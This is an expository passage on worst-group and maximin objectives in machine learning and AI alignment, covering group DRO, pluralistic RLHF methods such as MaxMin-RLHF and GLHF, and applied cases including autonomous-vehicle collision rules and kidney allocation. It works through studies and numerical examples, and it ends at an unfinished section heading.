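Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, ran a much larger test on hospital records. They predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days, using three databases, one of which supplied records for 212,140 patients. They grouped patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity, and tried five versions of worst-group training. With few exceptions, these versions did not improve on standard training for the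 worst group, for any other group or overall.

Some versions of worst-group training did harm. When Pfohl and colleagues grouped patients by age to predict deaths in hospital, it made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients. The only gain they found on this task was that predicted risks for patients aged 75 to 90 matched actual death rates slightly more closely. This is very close to levelling down, since younger patients lost accuracy and the group with the highest loss gained almost nothing.

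Differences in death rates help explain the result. About 4.1% of the oldest patients died in hospital, compared with 0.7% of the youngest. A model that predicted each group's death rate for everyone in it would have an average loss of 0.17 for the oldest group and 0.04 for the youngest, because outcomes are less uncertain when deaths are rarer. Group DRO therefore puts most weight on the oldest patients even if the model already predicts their outcomes about as well as possible. The version of Group DRO that subtracted this baseline loss from each group's loss did the least damage.

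Group DRO probably did better on Waterbirds because the model was relying on a shortcut that it could stop using. If the records contain too little information about a group, changing the weights can't supply it. Pfohl and colleagues recommend collecting data from more patients in the group, or finding new measurements that make outcomes easier to predict. They caution that worst-group training might show benefits with smaller models and datasets than the large ones they used.

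Konti and colleagues found small gains from group DRO when they trained models only on information that every group had. In the health survey, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 66.5% for the worst group and from about 70.9% to 72.3% for the best. Across the four heart hospitals, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 65.9% for the worst hospital and stayed at 77.3% for the best. Neither result is levelling down. The hospital result looks less favourable when measured by loss, which also reflects how confident each prediction was. The lowest loss at any hospital rose by 0.03, while the highest fell by only 0.009.

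Unlike a rule of strict equality, a worst-group objective never favours levelling down, but it can be indifferent to it. Hertweck and colleagues describe ten people who each need five units of food to survive when there are only 40 units. Everyone would die if the food were split equally, but eight would survive if they got full rations. Someone dies in both cases, so if utility depends only on survival, maximin over individuals ranks the two allocations equally, while leximin ranks saving eight higher.

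Trying to help rare groups can lower both average and worst-group accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues gave rare groups a fixed extra weight on MultiNLI, both fell by 1.6 points, apparently because the model overemphasised the rarest group and did worse on the others. Group DRO avoided this by adjusting the weights as the losses changed.

### What happens when badly served users leave?

These tests all use a fixed set of people, but dissatisfied users of a real product can leave. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* argues that standard training can then make a small disadvantage grow. If a group gets poor service, some of its members leave, so its share of the data shrinks. The developer then retrains the model on the remaining users, and the group gets even worse service.

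The paper describes the number of users in each group as follows:

users next round = users now × fraction who stay + newcomers

The analysis assumes that each user decides independently whether to stay, and that the fraction of a group who stay falls as the group's average loss rises, in the same way for every group. It also assumes that the number of newcomers from each group stays constant over time, however badly the system served earlier members, and that the developer retrains only on current users.

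One of its examples shows how an even split can collapse. Half the users want the answer −1 and half want 1, but the system must give everyone the same number. A user's loss is the squared distance between the answer and what they want, and a fraction e^(−loss) of users stay. The system minimises average loss by answering with the mean of what current users want. With equal groups, the answer is 0, everyone has a loss of 1, and about 37% of each group stay.

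Suppose chance gives one group a share of 1/2 + s. The mean moves towards that group by 2s, so its loss falls to about 1 − 4s and the other group's rises to about 1 + 4s. More of the larger group stay, and after the newcomers arrive its share is about 1/2 + (3/e)s, or 1/2 + 1.10s. Its excess over 1/2 grows by about 10% a round at first, and the answer ends up close to what the larger group wants. If the system minimised the worst group's loss instead, it would keep answering 0. Both groups would then lose users at the same rate, and the newcomers would reduce the excess to 0.37s.

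Protecting the smaller group raises average welfare only if the average includes the people who leave, as an average over a fixed population does. After the collapse, the average loss among remaining users is close to 0, down from 1 originally, because almost everyone who disliked the answer has gone. Among newcomers, half have a loss of about 0 and half a loss of about 4, for an average of 2. A utilitarian who planned several rounds ahead would also protect the smaller group, without giving the worst-off group any special priority.

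Protection also has to be strong enough. Suppose a group supplies half the newcomers and no group keeps more than 90% of its users in any round. To guarantee the group at least 20% of all users, the paper's theorem requires the system to keep at least 75% of that group's members each round.

The paper tested the idea on an autocomplete system, using tweets in African-American English and in standard American English. It used a form of worst-case training that needs no group labels. A thousand crowd workers each retyped ten tweets from one of the two sets, then rated the system and said whether they would use it again. For the African-American English tweets, worst-case training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the fraction of workers who would use the system again from 0.70 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for the standard American English tweets.

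If retention stayed at these levels, the average user of the first kind would stay for 6.7 rounds instead of 3.3, and the group would end up twice as large. But the multi-round results come from a simulation based on the survey answers, and the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they typed. Under worst-case training, satisfaction was also higher for the African-American English tweets than for the others, apparently because workers valued help with slang more than help with common words. The training loss did not capture that difference.

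The argument is weaker where people cannot leave. Residents who have no other way to reach a city office will keep using its assistant even if it serves them badly, so their share of the data will not shrink.

### How often do the mean and leximin agree?

Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, ranked the same systems by mean score and then by leximin, using each system's score for every query or user. The scores came from 24 search tasks in TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search technology, and from three tests of systems that recommend films, beers and books.

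Plain maximin would have been little use for comparing the systems, because 83% of them tied on their lowest score in one search task, and all of them tied in all three recommendation tests.

Diaz measured agreement between the mean and leximin rankings with Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, this is the fraction of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the fraction they put in opposite orders. The median across the 27 tests was 0.50, so the rankings agreed on about 75% of pairs. Values ranged from 0.21 (about 60% of pairs) to 0.91 (about 96%). All three recommendation tests had values of 0.68 or above. One system ranked 6th by mean score and 36th by leximin.

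The two criteria agree more often than they would by chance, but they are not interchangeable. The figures do not measure how much average welfare a developer would lose by using leximin, because τ counts every disagreement equally, however much the two systems' means differ. τ also covers all the systems, while a developer cares mostly about the best few. And leximin's ranking of two good systems may depend on a single query that neither handles well. Diaz suggests a smoother version that compares averages of several neighbouring scores. As the number of scores in each average rises, the ranking moves towards the ranking by mean.

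Rounding the scores also makes the two rankings agree more. If each score can only be 0 or 1, the rankings are identical, because the system with fewer zeros ranks higher on both. Likewise, when each person needs one prediction, which is either right or wrong, leximin over individuals always chooses the classifier with the highest average accuracy. The conflicts in the CelebA and Waterbirds results appear only because group DRO compares group averages.

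## What have worst-group methods done for language models trained on diverse preferences?

Unlike with labels for hair colour in a photograph, two people can want different answers to the same question without either being mistaken, so training a language model for its worst-served group means dealing with disagreement as well as error. Researchers have mostly compared such training with RLHF that pools everyone's choices into one reward model. That pooling can favour the majority even before a developer chooses whether to optimise for the average or the worst group.

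### How one reward model comes to favour the majority

Suppose 80% of people choose answer X over Y nine times in ten, and the other 20% choose X only one time in ten. Overall, people choose X 74% of the time. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's choices gives X a reward about 1.05 higher than Y's. Separate models would put X ahead by 2.2 for the majority and Y ahead by 2.2 for the minority. The pooled reward therefore understates how strongly the majority prefers X and wrongly ranks X above Y for the minority.

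*MaxMin-RLHF* proves a lower limit on this error when rewards are weighted sums of an answer's features. The limit rises as a group's choices become more distinctive and as its share of the population falls.

The paper also measured the error by using OpenAI's GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences. The table shows how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices correctly. The last column weights the two groups by their shares of the training users.

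| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

At 10:1, the model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss, but its population-weighted accuracy is about the same as at 1:1, so a developer who looked only at that average would see no problem. The paper's total weights both groups equally, so it falls from 68.6% to 56.8%.

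### A reward for each group

MaxMin-RLHF learns several reward models and then trains one language model for the group with the lowest reward. It does not need to know in advance who belongs to which group:

- The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
- The method assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
- It retrains each reward model on the people assigned to it, and repeats the assignment until the groups settle.
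- It then trains the language model in rounds. In each round, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the model towards that group's preferences.

In a test with 60 simulated users, 30 of each of two kinds, the method had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds of assignment. The test was easy because the developers had asked for two groups, which matched the actual number.

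The first language-model test used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write film reviews. Four-fifths of the preference data favoured positive reviews and one-fifth favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. The two groups' preferences were compatible, so the method could help the minority without making the majority much worse off.

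A larger test used Tulu 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of simulated groups. GPT-4 judged how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's from each group's point of view. The single-reward models in this table learned from ten majority users for every minority user.

| Pair | Majority, single reward | Majority, MaxMin | Minority, single reward | Minority, MaxMin |
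|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.1% | 57.5% | 45.1% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 54.5% | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| 3 | 56.0% | 57.8% | 45.0% | 55.6% |

MaxMin-RLHF did better for both groups in all three pairs. With the groups weighted 10:1, its average win rate was 1.4 to 3.5 points higher, so the results show no sign of a trade-off between the minority and the average. But the test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. A win rate also doesn't measure how much better an answer is, so it is only a rough measure of average welfare.

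The comparison also changes two things at once, because MaxMin-RLHF both keeps the groups' rewards separate and trains for the lowest one. Its advantage could come entirely from the separate rewards, in which case a model trained on their weighted average might have done just as well. People's choices also do not determine reward levels, so which group has the lowest reward may depend on an arbitrary constant.

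### Does the choice of welfare objective matter?

Zhong and colleagues' theory separates learning people's rewards from combining them. They assume that the developer knows which party made each choice. They also assume that a few shared features explain all the parties' rewards, so learning the rewards together can improve the estimates for one party with data from another. The developer then chooses a utilitarian, Nash or egalitarian objective. The Nash objective maximises the product of the parties' utilities.

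In the city's mild case, the product is 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54 under policy A and 0.82 × 0.80 = 0.66 under B, so the Nash objective favours B. In the severe case, the product is 0.09 under C and 0.014 under D, so the Nash objective favours C. The egalitarian objective also favours B in the mild case, but it favours D in the severe one. The product takes losses to the better-off party into account but, like the minimum, depends on where each party's zero is.

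Zhong and colleagues allow for uncertainty by choosing the policy that does best under unfavourable estimates of the rewards. This can change who seems worst off. Suppose a policy gives one party an estimated reward of 0.70, with a margin of error of 0.30, and another 0.55, with a margin of 0.05. Their pessimistic scores are 0.40 and 0.50, so the egalitarian objective gives priority to the first party, which may score lower only because it supplied less data. The theory limits how far the chosen policy falls short by the developer's chosen objective, but not how much average welfare is lost by choosing the egalitarian one.

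#### An experiment with real people

An earlier experiment did compare the objectives using the same reward model. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), small groups of people in the UK wrote opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters was given a group's opinions and generated 16 statements that the group might agree on. A reward model then predicted how much each person would agree with each statement, based on that person's written opinion.

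The system combined these predictions into a group score and showed people the highest-scoring statement, and they rated their agreement with it from 1 to 7. On questions that divided the group, everyone at least somewhat agreed with the statement in 41% of rounds when the system ranked statements by average predicted agreement, compared with 32% when the same model wrote a statement without ranking.

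Bakker and colleagues then ranked statements by the average, the product or the minimum of the predicted ratings. If the predictions were accurate, the statement chosen by each rule should have scored highest by that rule when people gave their actual ratings, but none did so reliably. The only clear difference was the opposite of what accurate predictions would produce, because statements with the highest predicted average got higher minimum ratings from people than statements with the highest predicted minimum.

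Bakker and colleagues suggest that the three rules mostly favoured the same statements, since choosing by the average already raised the lowest ratings a lot. Prediction errors may also have contributed, because they can distort a minimum more than an average. With five people, overestimating one person's rating by a point raises the predicted average by only 0.2, but it can raise the predicted minimum by a whole point.

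The experiment measured average and minimum agreement directly, so it is better evidence about welfare than a training loss. It supports Arrow's view that the two objectives often coincide in practice, at least when the options are statements written to find common ground. It provides little evidence about cases in which every option badly disappoints someone.

### Worst-group training without a reward model

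Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on people's choices without first fitting a separate reward model. It treats an answer's reward as high if training has made the answer more likely than it was under the original model. Suppose training doubles the probability of the answer someone chose and halves the probability of the one they rejected. The chosen answer's implied reward then exceeds the rejected answer's by ln 4, or 1.39, multiplied by a setting the developer chooses. If that setting is 0.1, the difference is 0.139 and the predicted probability of the person's choice is 53%. The loss is low when the predicted probabilities of people's choices are high.

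Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise this loss for the group where it is highest. Their method raises a group's weight as its losses accumulate, much as group DRO does, and adjusts for group size so that small groups are not disadvantaged merely by appearing less often. It also adds the user's group to the prompt, so the model can give different groups different answers, although all groups share the same model parameters.

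In simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, the method had lower worst-group loss than both ordinary training and a version that gave groups equal total weight. That version is the same as ordinary training when the groups are equally large. Because the rewards in the simulations were known, Ramesh and colleagues could also measure how much reward each group lost when the model chose the wrong answer. The largest such loss also fell. This measures welfare only for the group that lost most, so it does not show how average welfare changed.

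Their test with real opinions trained a 2-billion-parameter model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, a country's most popular answer counted as preferred to another answer chosen at random. Worst-group training lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the country the model served worst, and narrowed the gaps between countries. It gave more weight to two countries whose preferred answers the model was poor at identifying from the start.

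These results concern how well the model predicts choices, not average welfare. In the training data, an answer with 51% support in a country counted the same as one with 99%, and the data didn't include how strongly people felt. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too conservative and may lower average performance. They offer a version that combines the objective with the ordinary average, and they expect little benefit when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

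Using loss creates the same problem that group DRO had with hospital patients. If a group's members split 60:40 between two answers, even a model that predicts the split exactly has an average loss of 0.67, compared with 0.20 for a group that splits 95:5. Worst-group training would concentrate on the divided group even if the model already predicted its split exactly. The survey test removed most of this disagreement by using each country's most popular answer, but ordinary preference data would contain it. The model may also be doing much worse than it could for a group whose loss is below the maximum, as Brodkey and colleagues point out.

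#### Newer methods that do not name groups

Several methods from 2026 protect against disagreement or changes in preferences without a list of groups. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, leave the language model as it is and change how it selects an answer. The model generates several candidates, and the method estimates how a range of people would rate each one. It then scores a candidate by:

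V = −(1/b) × ln(average of e^(−b × rating))

V is close to the average rating when b is close to 0 and moves towards the lowest rating as b grows. Suppose half of people would rate one answer 0.9 and half would rate it 0.3, while everyone would rate another answer 0.55. The first answer has the higher average and still scores higher when b is 1, by 0.556 to 0.55. When b is 5, its score falls to 0.43, below the second answer's 0.55.

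Zou and colleagues report that their method reduced disagreement and very low ratings while average quality stayed competitive. They checked this against human ratings, so the evidence goes beyond training loss. In ordinary use, developers rarely have many people's ratings of each new answer, so the method estimates disagreement from how small changes to the input affect a reward model's scores. This estimate may miss people whose preferences the reward model never learned.

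Other methods train models for preferences that differ from those in the training data. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, train for the worst case among preference distributions close to the one they observed. This differs from training for the worst group. Suppose the city knows only that its majority makes up between 70% and 90% of users, and wants the policy with the highest average welfare under that policy's least favourable share. The least favourable share is 70% for policies A, B and C. Policy B beats A by 0.814 to 0.81, and C beats D by 0.66 to 0.12. Since the minority's share can rise only to 30%, its 0.02 gain under D never outweighs the majority's losses.

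Sahu and Wells found that their methods outperformed earlier ones when the mix of preferences changed, in tests of emotional tone, several measured objectives, and helpful and harmless replies. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to Nash learning in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*. They look for a policy that wins as often as possible against the strongest competitor when the estimated preferences are somewhat wrong. AI judges preferred their policy's summaries to those of the ordinary method in five of six set-ups, and performance under the original preferences stayed about the same. These are win rates, so a small gain for many people can hide a large loss for a few.

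### Different answers for different groups

In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues published groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), a method for overlapping groups that gives different groups different answers. Its benchmark for each group is the best fixed mixture of answers for that group, where a mixture assigns a probability to each answer, such as 70% to one and 30% to another.

GLHF keeps a mixture and a weight for every named group, including a group that contains everyone. It then learns from one comparison per person:

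- When a person arrives, GLHF combines the mixtures of all the groups they belong to, giving more influence to groups with higher weights.
- It draws one answer from this combined mixture and another at random from the rest, and asks the person to choose.
- It moves each of those groups' mixtures towards the answer that won.
- It raises a group's weight if that group's own mixture would have done better in the comparison than the combined one, and lowers it if it would have done worse.

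The final policy averages the policies from every round. The developer can also limit how far any mixture moves from a reference mixture.

Including the whole population as a group matters because smaller groups can overlap, so a good result for each of them does not guarantee an equally good average overall. Suppose three equally common kinds of user all value answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0. One group contains the first and second kinds, and another contains the second and third. If the policy gives X only to the second kind, each group averages 1/2 because both include that kind, but the whole population averages 1/3.

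#### Four coffees

The main experiment used results from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. Brodkey and colleagues set aside 375 people to help choose the groups and used the other 3,369 for the experiment. The groups were everyone together, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little coffee expertise, people with children and people who work from home.

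Brodkey and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and treated them as utilities. Each person in the training data supplied one simulated comparison, in which the coffee they had rated higher won. Under the limit on each mixture, a policy could serve one coffee about 73% of the time if it split the rest equally among the others. The researchers then calculated welfare from the ratings of people they had left out of training, and repeated this for 100 splits of the data.

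They measured each group's distortion against its best fixed mixture, so a value of 1 means the policy did as well as that mixture. The table gives each run's highest group distortion, averaged over all runs. It also includes a second experiment with written answers.

| Policy | Four coffees | Six written answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with all groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| One mixture from Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
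| One mixture from GLHF without subgroups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Every option equally often, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

A distortion of 1.28 means that a group gets about 78% of what its own best mixture would give it, while 1.08 means about 93%. For the population as a whole, distortion was 0.992 under GLHF, 1.005 under Nash learning and 1.012 under the other shared mixture. GLHF therefore improved average welfare by about 1% over Nash learning while doing much better for the worst group. Its distortion can fall below 1 because it gives different people different coffees, while the benchmark gives everyone the same mixture.

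Nash learning came within about half a percent of the best shared mixture for the population as a whole, but left one group more than a fifth below its own best. Both shared policies improved average welfare over serving the four coffees equally often, but made several groups worse off. When Brodkey and colleagues let Nash learning move further from equal shares, the population as a whole did better still, but women, people aged 45 or over and people with little coffee expertise did worse. These ratings from real people are direct evidence of a conflict between groups, which studies based on training loss cannot provide.

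None of the four policies maximises the lowest group utility, so the experiment does not show how a shared policy trained for the worst group would have performed. Distortion is a different standard from lowest group utility, because a group can have low utility even under its own best mixture. Brodkey and colleagues also say their results do not establish an advantage over other methods that use group membership.

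They chose their groups partly because the groups disagreed. In the data they set aside, the preferences of women, older people and people with little expertise ran opposite to those of the population overall. The gap of 0.20 between GLHF and Nash learning may therefore be larger than a developer would find with groups chosen for other reasons. The results were similar when the simulated choices included some randomness, with worst-group distortions of 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for Nash learning. With the noisiest choices they tried, a version of GLHF that compared random pairs of coffees did slightly worse than serving all four coffees equally often.

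#### Six answers about the sky

The second experiment used six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Four were correct but differed in technical detail and style, and two were false. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each answer from 1 to 10 while playing 16 kinds of person, who differed in age, education, technical background and taste in writing. Brodkey and colleagues combined separately generated ratings into 1,497 artificial respondents.

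GLHF again had the lowest worst-group distortion, at 1.07. Giving all six answers equally often did far worse here than in the coffee test, partly because it would give a third of users a false answer. An untrained mixture is a reasonable compromise only if all the options are fairly good.

The experiment with four coffees shows that, under human preferences, a policy that is good on average can be bad for some groups, and that knowing people's groups can help. The experiment with six answers shows that the method also works when the options are text and some of them are poor. But these policies only choose from a short list for a single question, whereas a chatbot has to write new answers to millions of prompts. The second experiment also measures one AI model's estimates of what people like. The model generated each rating separately, so the ratings could not capture individual tastes beyond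 the 16 descriptions.

Both experiments assume that a one-step increase in rating is worth the same to everyone and that the lowest rating has zero utility. Choosing a different zero point would change these distortions, because they are ratios of utilities.

### When do personal answers remove the conflict?

Giving every group its favourite answer satisfies both objectives if the system knows each user's group and one person's answer doesn't affect anyone else. Even then, one language model may not be able to serve every group equally well. Ramesh and colleagues told their model which country's opinions to give, and it still did worse for some countries than for others. Training that improves one group's answers changes parameters that also produce the other groups' answers, and the developer has limited data and computing power to divide among the groups.

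How the developer scores answers during training affects this competition. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) argue that a common method, which generates several answers to a prompt and scores each against the others, favours the most common preferences. Their version scores an answer against the average reward for that user's group. Suppose one group's rewards average 0.3 and another's average 0.8, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. An answer that earns 0.4 in the first group then gets the same score as one that earns 0.9 in the second.

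In a test with 6,000 users' film histories, the model had to pick the next film each user watched from four options. Accuracy rose from 63.8% to 65.8%. Accuracy measures average task performance rather than training loss, but it doesn't show which groups gained or how much they valued the improvement.

#### When the system does not know who is asking

GLHF requires people's group labels both in training and in use. MaxMin-RLHF can infer groups from choices, but a new user has not made any. Suppose 20% of users belong to a minority that chooses a plain answer over a technical one 73% of the time, while the majority does so only 27% of the time. The chance that a new user belongs to the minority rises to 40% after they choose the plain answer once, 65% after two such choices, and 83% after three. Until the user's group is clear, the system has to choose an answer that could suit either group,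 so average welfare and the worst-group objective can still lead to different answers.

Asking people directly would be faster, but some may not want to give their age, health or background to a chatbot. People may also have a reason to lie if the system serves one group better. Zhong and colleagues assume that people report their preferences honestly, and cite later work showing that methods like theirs do not always make honesty the best strategy.

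#### When answers affect other people

Personal answers can also harm people other than the user. If the city's assistant helps one resident get the last appointment of the week, another resident has to wait. The answer a landlord likes best may harm a tenant who never uses the assistant. The coffee experiment has no such effects, because a person's rating depends only on the coffee they drink. A developer who measured welfare from users' ratings of their own answers would miss these losses, whether the objective was the average or the minimum rating.

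Some decisions have to be the same for everyone. One question in Bakker and colleagues' study was whether to ban smoking in the home. The system's statement opposed a ban. Three of the four participants agreed with it, and the fourth somewhat disagreed. Separate statements for each person might have pleased all four, but a country would still need a single law on smoking in the home.

#### When facts or rules must be the same

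People may prefer different explanations of why the sky is blue, but the facts are the same for everyone. Brodkey and colleagues' experiment left both false answers available. A method that learns only from preferences could give a false answer more often to a group that liked it, and this would count as an improvement under its objective. The developer can prevent this by removing false answers for everyone, then letting detail and style vary by group.

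Safety rules limit the choice of answers in the same way, but people may disagree about the rules themselves. Suppose a strict rule on medical advice protects users who might misuse the advice but frustrates nurses who need exact doses. If the system could reliably recognise nurses, it could apply a different rule to them. But if anyone can claim to be a nurse, the developer has to choose one rule for both groups, and average welfare again conflicts with the welfare of the worst-off group.

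## Which deployed decisions suit a worst-group objective, and do compromises work better?

When one policy has to serve everyone, a worst-group objective is easiest to defend if the worst group gains a lot, other people lose little, and the change prevents a catastrophe. Speech recognition can meet all three conditions.

Suppose the city adds a phone line that transcribes what callers say. Eighty percent of callers speak the main dialect and 20% speak another. Version P of the software was trained on the recordings the city already had, and its utility is 0.90 for the majority and 0.30 for the minority. Version Q was trained on a more balanced set, and its utilities are 0.84 and 0.50.

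The worst-group objective selects Q, which lowers average welfare only from 0.78 to 0.772. Under Q, a majority caller may occasionally have to repeat a word, but a minority caller may be able to use the line for the first time. Someone could also die if the software mishears an urgent call, such as one giving the address of a gas leak. If the utility values leave out such rare disasters, they understate the case for Q. The situation is close to the one in which Rawls thought maximin reasonable, because callers whom the software already understands care little about being understood slightly better.

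### Leben's rule for collisions

Driverless cars are a harder case. In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), the philosopher Derek Leben proposed using maximin when a car cannot avoid putting someone in danger. *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) explains the rule with an example in which four pedestrians stumble into the road. The car will hit them even if it brakes, and if it swerves, it will hit a wall and probably kill its passenger.

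| Action | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.97 |

The car follows these steps:

- It finds the lowest chance of survival under each action.
- It chooses the action for which that chance is highest.
- If several actions tie, it removes the tied value and compares the next-lowest chances.
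- If they are still tied at the end, it chooses at random.

Here the car brakes, because 0.05 is more than 0.01, and on average 2.78 more people die than if it had swerved. The lowest chance of survival rises by only 0.04, but the passenger's chance rises from 1% to 99%, and the pedestrians become the worst-off people. The problem is that the rule ignores how many people are in each position. The car would also brake if there were forty pedestrians, and it would swerve if the 0.05 and the 0.01 were swapped.

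The rule for ties has a similar flaw. Suppose anyone the car hits, or drives into the wall, has a 1% chance of survival. The rule removes every 1% chance at once, which leaves only 99% chances under both actions, so the car chooses at random between endangering one person and endangering four. Ordinary leximin removes one person at a time. The second-worst-off person has a 1% chance if the car brakes and a 99% chance if it swerves, so under leximin the car swerves and endangers only one person.

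Leben replies that people who really did not know which position they would occupy might favour maximin, and that any moral rule has some counterintuitive results if followed consistently. The first reply is hard to accept in this example. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people would have a 79% chance of survival if the car swerved and 24% if it braked. Braking also fails to guarantee the acceptable outcome that Rawls required, since a pedestrian would have only a 5% chance of survival.

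Leben also considers whether the rule would discourage people from protecting themselves, because it gives priority to the person most likely to die. A cyclist without a helmet might fare better than one with a helmet. But such dilemmas are rare, and a helmet helps in other accidents, so this incentive is probably weak.

#### Keeling's critique

The philosopher Geoff Keeling argues against the rule in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). In *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (2021), Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues respond to his objections. They measure the severity of harm as well as the chance of a collision, because a rule based only on survival leaves out injuries that people survive. They agree with Keeling that maximin gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off person.

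They illustrate this with two options. In one, a single person has a 1% chance of suffering a harm of 1, the greatest possible, and nobody else is harmed. In the other, that person and any number of others are certain to suffer a harm of 0.99. A rule that minimises the greatest possible harm selects the second option, even if it harms a thousand people.

This example refutes a rule that ignores probabilities, but Leben's rule uses them. The worst-off person's expected harm is 0.01 in the first option and 0.99 in the second, so a maximin rule that compares people's prospects selects the first. The example with four pedestrians is better evidence against Leben's rule, which gives the wrong answer there even with every probability included.

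A car that could randomise would have a better maximin policy than always braking or always swerving. If it braked 51% of the time and swerved otherwise, everyone would have a 51% chance of survival. *Equal Chances or Fewer Victims?* (Matros, Bilen and Matros, 2026) found robust support in three experiments for a rule of this kind, which gives passengers and pedestrians equal chances. In this example, randomising this way would save an average of 2.55 people, more than twice as many as always braking but 1.42 fewer than always swerving.

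#### Ordinary driving

*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) rejects the view that trolley problems have little relevance to real cars. A developer who wants to avoid very large losses even in rare situations has reason to agree with Keeling. Still, a car spends far more time on smaller decisions, such as how much room to leave a cyclist when a truck is on its other side. Moving away from the cyclist puts the passenger at slightly more risk but may protect the cyclist from serious injury, so this decision suits a worst-group objective much better than a trolley problem does.

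Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that combines several principles. It scores each possible path by the average risk to road users, the differences between their risks, and the greatest harm anyone could suffer. It gives less weight to risks that people bring on themselves. Before comparing scores, it rules out paths above a maximum acceptable risk unless no other path is available, so the car may have to wait behind a cyclist instead of overtaking.

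In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues compared the new planner with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each kind of road user, risks to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower under the new planner, while risks to the car were similar. Harm to third parties in simulated accidents was also similar under both planners, though there were few accidents to compare. They did not test a planner that minimised average risk alone, so the results don't show whether the maximin part helped.

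### Kidneys for transplant

In the United States, 43,617 patients joined the waiting list for a kidney in 2021, and surgeons performed 25,490 transplants. Cao and colleagues explain that planners usually measure the benefit in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. Giving kidneys to the patients who would gain the most by this measure can leave some groups with very few transplants.

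Suppose there are 100 kidneys for 200 patients. A transplant would give 10 good years to each patient in one group of 100 and 4 to each patient in the other. Average welfare is highest if the first group gets every kidney, for an average of 5 years across all 200 patients. Under the worst-group objective, about 71 kidneys go to the second group, because both groups then gain 2.86 years on average. The total benefit is then 43% below the maximum. An equal lottery would give the groups averages of 5 and 2 years, with a total benefit 30% below the maximum.

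Every rule leaves 100 patients without a kidney and changes only who they are, so the worst-group objective is not favoured here even though going without may be catastrophic. The answer also depends on whether the planner compares years gained or whole lives, as in Harsanyi's example of the two pneumonia patients.

The losses may be smaller in real transplant systems. Cao and colleagues cite research by Dickerson and others, which found that fairness caused little loss in the standard model of kidney exchange, where patients with incompatible donors swap donors.

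The table shows how much other people lose in total for each unit the worst-off group gains when a decision maker switches from the average-best policy to maximin.

| Decision | Loss to others per unit gained | What happens to the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Phone line, P to Q | 1.2 | Fewer dangerous misunderstandings |
| Kidneys | 2.5 | Different patients go without |
| Collision, swerve to brake | 3.8 | Four people probably die instead of one |
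| City assistant, C to D | 156 | The minority is still served very badly |

Someone who gives moderate extra weight to the worse off could accept the first row and perhaps the second. In the third row, the units are chances of survival, so extra weight for the passenger is harder to justify when the pedestrians would be almost as badly off in the passenger's place.

### Systems that look for agreement

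Some deployed systems select for agreement across groups instead of raising the lowest utility. Polis, a platform for public consultations, shows people short statements by other participants and asks whether they agree. It sorts people into opinion groups by how they vote, then scores each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used this measure, called group-aware consensus, to help choose principles for a chatbot based on the votes of about 1,000 Americans.

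Suppose 90% of one group and 50% of another agree with statement X, while 60% and 55% agree with statement Y. Group-aware consensus ranks X higher, because X scores 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 and Y scores 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33. Maximin ranks Y higher, because Y's lowest rate of agreement is 55% and X's is 50%. Group-aware consensus therefore lets a large rise in one group's agreement outweigh a small fall in another's. The two rules are most alike when hardly anyone in some group agrees, because a rate near zero makes the whole product small.

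Rates of agreement also leave out how much people care. A statement that everyone mildly accepts can outrank one that most people strongly support but a few oppose. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar criticism of the Borda rule, which ordinary reward models resemble: it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition.

### Four compromises

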